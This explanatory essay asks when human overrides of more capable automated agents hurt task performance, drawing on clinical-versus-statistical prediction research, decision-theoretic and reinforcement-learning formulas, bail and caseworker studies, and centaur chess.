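# What task performance costs when less capable people override more capable agents

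## What an override is and what "less capable" means

An override happens when a person replaces an automated system's action or recommendation with their own. The system, called the agent, may be anything from a scoring formula simple enough to calculate by hand to a self-driving car. The agent is often better at the task, at least on average, than the person who overrules it, and in those cases the override tends to make the result worse.

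A navigation system proposes the ring road and estimates a thirty-minute trip, but the driver distrusts the ring road at that hour, goes through the town centre and arrives after forty minutes. The driver has overridden the agent by replacing its action, taking the ring road, with a different one. Nobody knows whether the override added ten minutes, because that car never took the ring road. The thirty minutes were a forecast, and a crash might have turned them into fifty. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the agent's action had stood, and we need an estimate of it to calculate how much an override worsened performance. For the driver, the travel times of other cars on the ring road would help. There is much less evidence when a judge jails a defendant with a low risk score, since nobody can observe what that defendant would have done if released.

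### Five forms of intervention

The simplest form of override is the veto, in which a person rejects the agent's recommendation. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a plant operator whose monitoring system reports that a pump needs replacing. The operator ignores the warning and leaves the pump in place. The veto applies only to that recommendation, and the system continues to issue warnings as usual. A person who rejects a recommendation always chooses an alternative, even if it is only to leave things as they are.

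A person may also keep the recommendation but change a number in it. If a warehouse system orders 500 crates and the manager raises the order to 700, only the extra 200 are the manager's decision, and the change affects one order. But if the plant operator raises the threshold at which pressure fluctuations trigger a warning, the change replaces the system's decision on every fluctuation between the old threshold and the new one for as long as it stays in force, including those the operator never looks at.

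In a takeover, the person assumes continuous control of a vehicle or robot. Herrmann's example is a driver who sees an automatically parking car about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, then takes the wheel and parks by hand. Herrmann says that a driver in an ordinary car checks and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A one-minute takeover therefore replaces 120 to 600 small corrections, and there is no single recommendation to compare with the person's choice. The takeover lasts until the person hands control back. The change of control can reduce performance, whoever is the better driver, because a person who was looking elsewhere needs a moment to grasp the situation.

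Shared autonomy blends a person's commands with an agent's to control a robot. For example, a person steers a robot arm towards a cup with a joystick while the agent computes its own path to the handle, and the arm follows a mixture of the two. The person replaces only part of the agent's command, but does so continuously while pushing the stick.

Lastly, the agent may stop and ask a person what to do. For example, a driverless car waiting behind a parked lorry may ask a remote worker whether to pass it. The answer replaces whatever the car would otherwise have done, which may only have been to keep waiting, and it applies only to that lorry. The agent chooses which cases reach a person, whereas in a veto or a takeover the person chooses when to intervene. Much of the trouble with overrides comes from how people make that choice.

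The duration of an override deserves more attention than it usually gets. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for changes that end by themselves, after a set time or a single case, and treats a lasting change as a reconfiguration of the system. This distinction matters in practice. Some truck drivers switch off the brake assistant near motorway entries, where cars cutting in trigger unwanted braking, and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A driver who forgets meant to override one braking event but also overrides all the later ones, including any that would have prevented a collision, even though a tally would count only one override.

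### "Less capable" describes an average

A person is less capable than an agent if they achieve worse results on average when each does the same task alone. The less capable person may still be right in a particular case. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* gives the example of an algorithm that is right 75 percent of the time and a person who is right 65 percent. Suppose the two answer the same 400 yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 195 questions and both are wrong on 35. They disagree on the other 170, where the algorithm is right 105 times and the person 65 times.

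The less capable person is right in 38 percent of the disagreements, which is probably often enough to sustain anyone's confidence. A person who overrides the algorithm in every disagreement ends up with 260 right answers, compared with 300 for the algorithm alone. If the person could identify the 65 disagreements in which they were right and override only those, the total would be 365.

In practice the mistakes overlap, because both the person and the algorithm tend to get hard questions wrong. The algorithm still gets 40 more questions right however much the mistakes overlap, so the fewer questions they disagree on, the smaller the share of those the person gets right. If they disagree on only 100 questions, the person is right on 30 and the algorithm on 70.

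The Behavioral Scientist article points out that anyone who could systematically predict which cases the algorithm gets wrong could use the prediction to improve the algorithm. But this works only if someone can add the knowledge to the algorithm in time. A driver who has just passed a sign saying that the bridge is closed has information that the navigation system may not receive until tomorrow.

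For somebody who knows nothing more about a case, the agent's better average is a reason to follow it in that case. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, answer the objection that averages have no bearing on a single case. They imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has five live rounds and one empty chamber, and the other has one live round and five empty chambers. No prisoner who wanted to live would be indifferent between them because there will be only one shot.

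Grove and Meehl concede a related problem, which is that every case belongs to many groups at once and the success rate differs from group to group. An agent that is right 75 percent of the time overall might be right 90 percent of the time in one group and 40 percent in another. A stronger agent can therefore be wrong in a kind of case that a person can recognise. If Herrmann's parking system cannot detect the soil around a tree, it will go wrong at one tree after another, and the driver can see when there is a tree. A mediocre parker who took over only at trees would improve on the system, because an override helps wherever the person is more likely than the agent to be right (assuming that all mistakes are equally bad).

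The ranking can also change. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention a comparison in which a critical care doctor predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severely ill patients. The doctor had examined the patients and so had information that the score lacked. A successor, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgment at predicting which intensive care patients would survive to leave hospital. Whether a person is "less capable" therefore depends on the task, the version of the agent and what each side knows.

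### Two kinds of error

A person who can override an agent can err by overruling it when it is right or by letting its decision stand when it is wrong. The second error is automation bias if the person accepts the agent's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Early researchers worried mostly about automation bias. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which experienced pilots made dangerous decisions by following faulty advice, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers because of flawed computer output.

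The first error matters more when the agent is better. In one study that In-Mind cites, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from CT scans with around 60 percent accuracy, while an AI system reached 80 percent. When a radiologist disagrees with an agent like that, the radiologist is usually the one who is mistaken. In-Mind reports the same pattern in baggage screening and face matching, where people do better with the agent's help than without it but worse than the agent alone. A hospital that compared only assisted and unassisted doctors would see the improvement but not that the agent does better alone.

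Overriding a more capable agent reduces task performance mainly through this first error, but a policy against overrides can increase the second. In the example of the 400 questions, a ban on overrides would keep the 105 correct answers that the person would have spoiled, but it would also keep the 65 wrong answers that the person could have corrected. Advice to be sceptical of the machine tends to have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, people have to get better at judging whether they or the machine is right when they disagree, and current systems usually give them little information to help with this.

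On NASA's Mercury flights of the early 1960s, manual control caused some problems and solved others. The astronauts were test pilots who did not want to be passengers, so they pressed for manual control of the thrusters that pointed the capsule, and got it in addition to the automatic system. According to Behavioral Scientist, Alan Shepard tried the manual control on the first flight, forgot to turn it off when he went back to automatic, and wasted fuel. Scott Carpenter started the re-entry procedure late, left both systems on for ten minutes, ran out of fuel on the way down and overshot the target by 250 miles. But when John Glenn's automatic system began wasting fuel by firing the thrusters needlessly, he switched to manual and saved enough for re-entry. On the last flight the automatic system failed, and Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule by hand and landed on target.

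Without manual control, Shepard and Carpenter would have used less fuel, and Cooper might well have died. Measuring how much overrides reduce performance on ordinary days is not enough to decide whether people should keep the power to override, so the two questions need separate answers.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists encountered the problem long before self-driving cars existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing forecasts about people made by an expert's judgment with forecasts made by a formula or table. He found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the passage that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Nearly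 all the forecasts concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to make a sweeping generalisation.

The result held up. Grove and Meehl later concluded that even the one exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Of the 136 studies in their own review, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 found the two about equal. They counted a study as favouring one method only if the gap was at least as large as roughly 60 percent correct against 50 percent. They had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common.

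Perhaps the oldest such comparison, published by the sociologist Burgess in 1928, shows how these scores can mislead. Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were for or against each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Predictions of success were right 76 percent of the time for the count and 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69 percent of the time for the count and 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists, the weaker judges, therefore seem to have been better at predicting success. But they had set aside an unknown number of parolees as doubtful, while the count covered everyone.

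All these studies compare a clinician with a formula, each working alone. They show which is less capable, but not what happens when the clinician sees the formula's answer and can depart from it. That question is hard to avoid in practice, because the two often disagree and, as Grove and Meehl remark, a dental school cannot both admit an applicant and reject him.

In one study in Meehl's book, Melton had fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven of the counselors were less accurate than a formula that used only an aptitude test and high school rank. Counselors who knew the formula's forecast still tended to do worse than the forecast itself, though the difference was of borderline significance. However, poor forecasters who used the formula's forecast caught up with the good ones.

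Dawes and colleagues reported in 1993 that when clinicians tried to improve on a model's output, they had done worse than the model alone in every context researchers had tested, though there were only a few. In one of these, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality questionnaire profiles, and their judgments were less valid than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran a similar experiment about baseball. They told people, correctly, that when two non-pitchers were candidates for a most valuable player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct choices, but neither the baseball experts nor the non-experts averaged that many. The experts, who could perhaps have remembered some of the winners, did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they used the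 rule less often.

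## How to calculate the cost of an override

In the baseball experiment, anyone could count the correct answers lost by departing from the rule, because every award had one known winner. Most overrides are harder to score. An override's effect on performance is easiest to calculate when each decision has two options and somebody eventually learns which was right. A person who overrides a "yes" must then choose "no", so the override is right exactly when the agent was wrong.

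### Counting corrections and new errors

Let e be the agent's error rate, h the share of its errors that the person catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns. Each correction brings a benefit B, and each new error has a cost C. The agent is wrong in a fraction e of cases and the person fixes a fraction h of those. It is right in the other 1 − e, and the person spoils a fraction f of those. Compared with letting every decision stand, the average effect per decision is:

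net effect = e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C

Suppose an agent decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and a person overrides 100 of its decisions. If the person picks the 100 at random, about 10 of them will be errors, the same share as in all 1,000 decisions. The overrides fix those 10 errors and create 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90 percent to 82 percent. If 40 of the 100 are errors, the person has done four times better than chance, but accuracy still falls to 88 percent. If 60 are errors, accuracy rises to 92 percent.

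| Agent errors among the 100 overrides | Correct decisions overturned | h | f | h ÷ f | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 82% |
| 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 6 | 88% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.056 | 9 | 90% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 13.5 | 92% |

The person who overrode 40 real errors caught two fifths of the agent's mistakes. They could describe each catch to a manager, and both might well conclude that the overrides were helping. The 60 decisions they spoiled are much less memorable, particularly if nobody checks them.

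Override precision, p, is the share of overridden decisions in which the agent would have been wrong. If correcting an error gains B and introducing one loses C, each override is worth p·B − (1 − p)·C on average. Overrides break even when p = C ÷ (B + C), which is 50 percent if B and C are equal.

Assuming equal stakes simplifies the calculation, but stakes are probably rarely equal in medicine. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) score diagnostic tests with a formula of the same form, subtracting a weighted count of false alarms from the count of correct detections. They get the weight from the lowest risk at which a patient would want treatment. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20 percent risk of cancer, but not at a lower one, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues doubt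 that many men would require a 50 percent risk, the threshold that treats the two as equally bad.

With that man's preferences, break-even precision depends on the direction of the override. If the agent advises against a biopsy and the doctor orders one, a correct override finds a cancer and a mistaken one causes a needless biopsy, so the doctor needs to be right only 20 percent of the time. If the agent recommends a biopsy and the doctor cancels it, a correct override prevents a needless biopsy and a mistaken one misses a cancer, so the doctor needs to be right 80 percent of the time. The person who found 40 errors in 100 overrides lowers accuracy by two points in either case. But if a needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm, those overrides produce a net gain of 100 units if they all ordered biopsies (40 × 4 − 60) and a net loss of 200 if they all cancelled them (40 − 60 × 4).

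### Why better agents are harder to correct

Break-even precision doesn't depend on the agent's accuracy. When the stakes are equal, it is 50 percent whether the agent is right 60 percent or 99 percent of the time. But it gets much harder to reach as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to find.

Before the person looks at a case, the odds that the agent is wrong are e to 1 − e, or 1 to 9 for an agent with a 10 percent error rate. What the person notices multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often they would notice it when the agent is wrong than when it is right. With equal stakes, an override breaks even when the odds reach 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − e) ÷ e, which is 9 at a 10 percent error rate and 99 at 1 percent. With unequal stakes, the minimum is that number times C ÷ B. The h ÷ f column in the table is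 the likelihood ratio for the person's overrides taken together, and accuracy returns to 90 percent when it reaches 9.

If the person in the last row oversees a better agent, one that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and h and f stay the same, the person catches 6 of the 10 errors and overturns 44 of the 990 correct decisions. Accuracy falls from 99 percent to 95.2 percent, even though the same person improved the old agent's accuracy. To avoid lowering the new agent's accuracy, a person who caught 99 percent of its errors could overturn no more than 1 percent of its correct decisions.

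In practice, h and f would probably change. People may notice that the agent has improved and override it less. The remaining errors may be too subtle for anyone to catch, or so absurd that anyone would catch them. Some evidence has a likelihood ratio well above 99, such as a sign saying that the bridge on the agent's route is closed.

Disagreement alone is much weaker evidence that the agent is wrong. If a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, and their mistakes are independent of the agent's, they disagree with it in a share a of the cases where it is wrong and 1 − a of the cases where it is right. The likelihood ratio is therefore a ÷ (1 − a). In the example of the 400 questions, the person was right 65 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. The algorithm was right 75 percent of the time, so overriding it improves accuracy only if the ratio is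 above 3. This is why overriding it in every disagreement lost 40 right answers.

The number of correct decisions at stake also explains a result in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which compared two ways of combining people with an AI across ten datasets. In one, a person decided, saw the AI's advice and could change their mind. In the other, a person and the AI decided independently, and a second person broke any tie. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate because it kept more of the AI's correct choices, which were far more common than its mistakes, even though it didn't filter out more of those mistakes. When people decided before seeing the AI's advice, they seldom gave way to correct advice.

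### When the replacement can also be wrong

A doctor who rejects a dose has to choose another, and both may be wrong. When there are more than two options, a person can catch an error without correcting it, so override precision alone makes overrides look better than they are.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, handle this by sorting overrides into rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, regressions, which do the reverse, and replacements of one wrong answer with another, which leave accuracy unchanged. The rescue rate and the regression rate are shares of all overrides, so:

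change in accuracy = override rate × (rescue rate − regression rate)

In the 1,000-case example, 60 of the person's 100 overrides were of real errors. If the person finds the right replacement for only half of those 60, there are 30 rescues and 40 regressions, and accuracy falls to 89 percent instead of rising to 92. If r is the chance that the replacement is right when the agent was wrong, the benefit term in the net-effect formula becomes e·h·r·B, and break-even precision at equal stakes rises to 1 ÷ (1 + r), which is 67 percent for r = 0.5. This still treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption for doses, where a person could replace a slightly low dose with a tenfold overdose.

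Ma and Zhang's overriders are AI models, not people, but their experiment gives some idea of how r behaves. They gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three models and took each model's most frequent answer over 16 attempts. When that answer was wrong, the correct one appeared among the 16 attempts only 43 percent of the time. A reviewer who could only choose from those attempts could not have corrected the other 57 percent.

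They also let a second model override the first if enough of its eight attempts agreed on a different answer. When the second model was less accurate, it spoiled more answers than it fixed if five or six matching attempts were enough, but fixed more than it spoiled if seven or eight had to match. We would expect this from the likelihood ratio, since a weaker judge should need stronger evidence. But the changes in accuracy ranged only from −1.19 to +0.52 percentage points, and none was clearly different from zero. When all eight attempts had to match, these weaker models changed the answer on just two distinct questions.

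### Tasks with many steps

Each decision a driver makes changes the situation the driver faces next. We can compare how well the rest of the task is likely to go with and without an override, even if there is no right answer to check the override against.

The standard tools come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, set them out in order to find out when changing a program's behaviour improves it, and the same mathematics applies when the change comes from a person. The value V(s) of a situation s is the total reward we can expect if the agent makes every decision from there on. Let Q(s, a) be the total we can expect if somebody takes action a now and the agent makes every later decision. The advantage of the action is the difference:

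A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The cost of one override is V(s) − Q(s, a), the negative of the advantage. V(s) is the value of position s if the agent keeps control, and Q(s, a) is its value if the person takes action a and the agent then resumes.

In the example of the driver who distrusted the ring road, each minute of travel counts as a reward of −1. At the first junction, the expected trip is 30 minutes if the driver follows the navigation system throughout. If the driver turns towards the town and follows the system from then on, the expected trip is 34 minutes, so the turn costs 4. Five minutes later, there are 29 minutes left, and the system suggests a way back to the ring road. The driver refuses again and now has 35 minutes left, so the refusal costs 6. The whole trip takes 40 minutes instead of 30, and the two costs add up to the 10-minute difference.

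They always add up in this way (on average, once chance delays come in), and Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma is the general statement. Let W be the expected total reward when a person overrides some of the agent's actions, and V the expected total when the agent acts alone from the same starting point. Then:

W − V = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γ·A(s₁, a₁) + γ²·A(s₂, a₂) + …]

E stands for the average over the situations and actions that occur when the person and the agent work together. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. To prove the formula, we write each advantage as the expected reward from that step, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. When we add the advantages together, the values in the middle cancel, leaving only the total reward and the starting value. If the agent always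 does the same thing in the same situation, every step the person doesn't override has an advantage of zero, so only the overridden steps contribute to the sum.

Kakade and Langford write the sum as an average advantage multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − γ). When γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100, so an average loss of a tenth of a point per step adds up to 10 points over the task.

The average must be taken over the situations that the person and the agent reach together, which may differ from those the agent reaches alone. If people watch recordings of the agent's own drives and say what they would have done, the test misses every situation that their earlier overrides would have created. Kakade and Langford show that when each step has a small probability α of an action that replaces the agent's, the error in the estimate from the agent's own situations shrinks with α². The test could be badly wrong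 for somebody who intervenes constantly.

Scoring only the first action of a takeover can also be misleading. Suppose an agent is following a tractor, and a driver takes over and pulls out to overtake. If the agent resumed control at that moment, it would drop back behind the tractor, so pulling out appears to lose a few seconds. Completing the pass then appears to gain far more. The sum of the two scores is right, but an analyst who scored only the first action would record a good takeover as a mistake.

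### Adding the cost of the handover

The lemma leaves out any loss from the change of control itself, unless the description of the situation includes who is in control and how ready they are. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for each handover. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) does this, and penalizes the number of switches separately from the amount of human control. If two patterns of switching give the same performance and the same amount of human control, the one with fewer switches is better, because each switch adds to the person's mental load.

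*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a rule for when a takeover is worth its handover cost. The saving from a takeover is the expected future cost with the agent in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control. Attempting a takeover is worthwhile only if that saving, multiplied by the probability that the person gains control, is at least as large as the cost of taking over. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with one controller standing in for the person and another for the agent.

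| Who controls the drone | Total cost (lower is better) | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Simulated person throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Person whenever the drone is far off target | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Banik and Hovakimyan's rule | 40.5 | 1.8 |

Giving the person control whenever the drone was far off target did worse than leaving either controller in charge throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but that can't be the whole explanation, since their own rule switched about twice as often. Timing seems more likely to be the problem. In their model, the penalty for a takeover grows with the drone's distance from its target, so a rule that waits for a large error takes over when the penalty is highest. No human pilot took part. The simulated person was slightly the better controller, so poor handovers can worsen the result even when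 the person taking over isn't the weaker controller.

### Estimating the counterfactual outcome

All of these calculations need an estimate of the counterfactual outcome. Researchers estimate it in four main ways, each with its own bias.

Re-simulation restarts the task from the moment of intervention and lets the agent continue, as Waymo does with takeovers of its cars. Kakade and Langford estimate advantages in much the same way: they return to a situation, try an action and then follow the agent's behaviour. They point out that assuming the ability to restart is much stronger than assuming only experience that can't be rewound. Outside a computer game, the restart happens in a model of the world, so errors in the model affect the estimate. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the agent will seem to have needed less help than it did.

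Another approach compares decision-makers who receive similar cases by chance. It is useful when we see outcomes only for the option somebody chose, which is known as the selective labels problem. If a court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, a lenient judge releases some people like those a strict judge detains, and their behaviour indicates what the detained defendants would have done. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used this approach to study bail in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They took the defendants below a given risk score, measured misconduct among those each judge released, and extrapolated from judges who released different shares of the group to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in it were released. They repeated this for many cutoffs so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If the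 release rates differed, a judge who was merely stricter would look like a better predictor.

The extrapolation may be wrong, particularly for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. The method also assumes that researchers know what the decision-makers were trying to achieve. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the method to Swedish caseworkers who decide which jobseekers get a place on a support programme. An algorithm recommends places for those least likely to find work by themselves. Giving them the places should mean that more of the people left to search alone find jobs, but the share of them who found jobs was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers than it would have been under the algorithm.

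That could mean that the caseworkers predicted badly, or that they were giving places to people who would benefit more from them. Poor prediction is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because caseworkers did better than random assignment when they recorded a good chance of finding work as their reason for departing from the algorithm. But departures from the algorithm reduced employment overall, whatever else the caseworkers were trying to achieve.

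Experiments can grant or remove the right to decide. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. This measures the loss from removing the managers' judgment altogether. Letting managers amend the algorithm's lists might have a different result.

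Where the law requires a human decision, researchers can usually randomise only whether the person sees the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is enough to measure how seeing the recommendation changes a judge's errors. Suppose a judge sees the recommendation in a random half of cases and releases 20 more harmless defendants without bail in that half. Since the two halves are alike, the judge must also have demanded bail from 20 fewer harmless defendants there, even though nobody can identify them. The paper can only place the performance of the algorithm alone within a range, because the algorithm would have released some people from whom the judge demanded bail, and nobody observed how they would have behaved without it. Calculating the net effect of overriding requires knowing that performance.

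Taking part in an experiment can also change how people treat the agent. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores in every case, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of showing scores in all cases. Judges might also follow the scores less after seeing too many high-risk warnings or too many mistakes. In each of these models, one case affects the decision in the next, but the usual analysis assumes that cases are independent. Giving some judges scores in a larger share of their cases than others would help measure the problem, but few studies of algorithms have done so.

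Finally, a stronger judge can score both options, as a chess engine does when it compares a player's move with the alternatives, or as a panel of specialists might do with a disputed diagnosis. This is often the easiest method because it needs neither an experiment nor an observed outcome. But a judge trained on the same data as the agent may make the same mistakes, and will then give a person a lower score for correcting them. In tasks with many steps, a strong judge also tends to score each action as if strong play will follow. It may therefore favor an action that only an expert could follow up, even though a weaker agent is about to resume control.

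## Chess teams of people and engines

Chess is the best-known apparent exception to the pattern of people making a more capable agent's results worse. In the years after 2005, people working with chess programs seemed to beat programs playing alone, even though the programs were much stronger than the people.

### Scoring a replaced move

Overrides are easier to score in chess than almost anywhere else. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, so nobody can defend a bad override by saying the person had another goal, as the Swedish caseworkers may have had. Anyone can set up a position again and play on from it as often as they like. A chess program, or engine, can also evaluate almost any position in seconds, usually better than the person who chose the move.

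Players' strength also has a common scale, the Elo rating. A player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. For a player rated D points below the opponent, it is:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(D/400) is 100 and E is 1 ÷ 101, so the weaker player expects about one point in 100 games, from one win or two draws. A strong club player rated 2250 is 800 points below an engine rated 3050. The comparison is approximate because people and engines earn most of their ratings in separate pools, but the gap is certainly large. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (May 2025) reported that an engine playing without one of its knights had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz.

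The rating gap predicts what happens if the person chooses every move. To measure the effect of replacing a single move, we compare the expected scores after the engine's move and the person's move. Suppose a team that plays the engine's move would win 30 percent of the time, draw 60 percent and lose 10 percent, for an expected score of 0.60. If the person's move changes those chances to 20, 65 and 15 percent, the expected score is 0.525. The override therefore lowers the expected score by 0.075 points. This is the value-based cost of the step when the game's result is the only reward.

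Engines usually evaluate positions in pawns, and half a pawn matters much more in a level game than when one side is a queen ahead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan notes that people make markedly larger errors, as measured by an engine, once either side is ahead by even half a pawn. He therefore scales each error to the evaluation of the position.

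In a drawn position, replacing the engine's move with a slightly worse one may not change the result. If the opponent never errs and both the person's move and the engine's keep the draw, each is worth exactly half a point, even if the engine rates its own a third of a pawn higher. A person could make several such replacements and still draw, then lose the half point with one more. An override that slightly improves on the engine's move also gains nothing if the opponent still holds the draw.

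### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. Teams like this, in which a person consults one or more engines and chooses the move, were later called centaurs. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format, both men used the engine Fritz 5 and a database of games, and they tied 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The engines may well have narrowed the gap between them, though six games is a small sample. Fritz did not play alone, so we cannot tell from the match whether either man improved on its moves.

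The freestyle tournaments that began in 2005 admitted any combination of people and computers. A team called ZackS won the first of the eight PAL/CSS events, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three computers. Kasparov attributed their win to the way they directed their computers' analysis. It is very unlikely that they won by finding better moves than the engines without help. *The Rise and Fall* describes the core skill of the best centaurs as making an engine examine a particular line more deeply than it would by default. The human then overrides the engine's choice of what to analyse, but the engine still evaluates the moves.

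ZackS's win is good evidence that a well-run team of amateurs could beat a grandmaster who used an engine less well. It is much weaker evidence that people with engines played better than engines alone, because it was one tournament and the main rivals were also teams of people and engines.

Regan had far more data. He used Stockfish 4, a later engine, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. (A performance is one entrant's play in one event or part of a match.) Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing Stockfish's preferred move most often, but slightly less than half of the top places for lowest average error per move. The engines did well on error because of one series of matches that gave them two hours for the first 40 moves. Most freestyle teams had less time, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them.

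Correspondence chess grandmaster Nickel (2014) recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs, teams of people and engines, generally did better than engines alone in those years. Their advantage was larger in round-robin tournaments than in open events, where they learned their next opponent's name at short notice. This suggests that much of what people added was preparation before the game.

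### The score of 53 to 42

In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of the 29 rounds, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Popular accounts of centaur chess often report that centaurs won 53 games and engines won 42. Those figures are points, and they probably come from an interim report by Nickel, who directed the tournament.

The centaurs' score of 53.5 out of 96 is 55.7 percent, which the Elo formula converts to an advantage of about 40 rating points. If centaurs and engines had been equally strong, a split of the 37 decisive games at least this uneven would still have happened by chance about one time in ten. Centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. At those rates, they would have scored about 54 percent if they had played equal numbers of games with White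 and Black, an advantage of about 30 points.

The engines' computers also mattered. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, while a typical entrant had four or six. This engine won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22. The centaurs' whole lead came from their other 66 games against engines, in which they scored 58 percent.

The comparison was also not between the same teams with and without their people. Nine entrants usually played as centaurs but left an engine to play when they had other obligations. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, a participant's account, complains that reports praising the quality of the chess overlooked the effect of blunders, missed games and absent centaurs. Anson Williams, who played with a team of helpers, won with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand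 wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

Still, the games show fairly well what people were doing. Centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins over engines with White, and Nickel concludes that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening. An engine that plays automatically is predictable, so opponents can prepare for it. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, a profile of the eventual runner-up, describes how Alcala saw another player beat one such entrant's French Defence and prepared for the same opening. During the game, centaurs compared engines, decided how long to think, chose between moves that the engines rated equally, and told an engine to look further into a critical line.

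One missed win shows why directing the engines' analysis could matter. Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, could have forced a win with a queen check, but the line required a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the position as a draw. Günes trusted them, played a rook move instead and reached an equal ending. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three. With the next few obvious moves entered by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes's opponent had noticed the check during the game because a third engine, Komodo, showed it.

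Centaurs also lost time and made operating mistakes because their human players had to enter moves by hand. An automatic engine could analyse without interruption, including on its opponent's time, and sometimes found key moves that centaurs had underestimated.

### Correspondence chess after neural networks

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its world championship is in effect a contest between teams of people and engines ("centaurs"). Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd title, describes what people used to contribute in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023).

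In one of Edwards's earlier games, engines rated castling as the best move. It kept an extra pawn but led to an ending that the opponent could block and draw. Edwards overrode the engines with a rook move and reached a winning ending, though the engines could not search far enough ahead to find the win. In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, Edwards prepared a bishop move that appears to lose a piece at low search depth, checked it with a computer and won.

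Edwards thinks that the newest engines, which evaluate positions with neural networks, have ended most such opportunities. The results of the world championship finals support this:

| Final | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 136 | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
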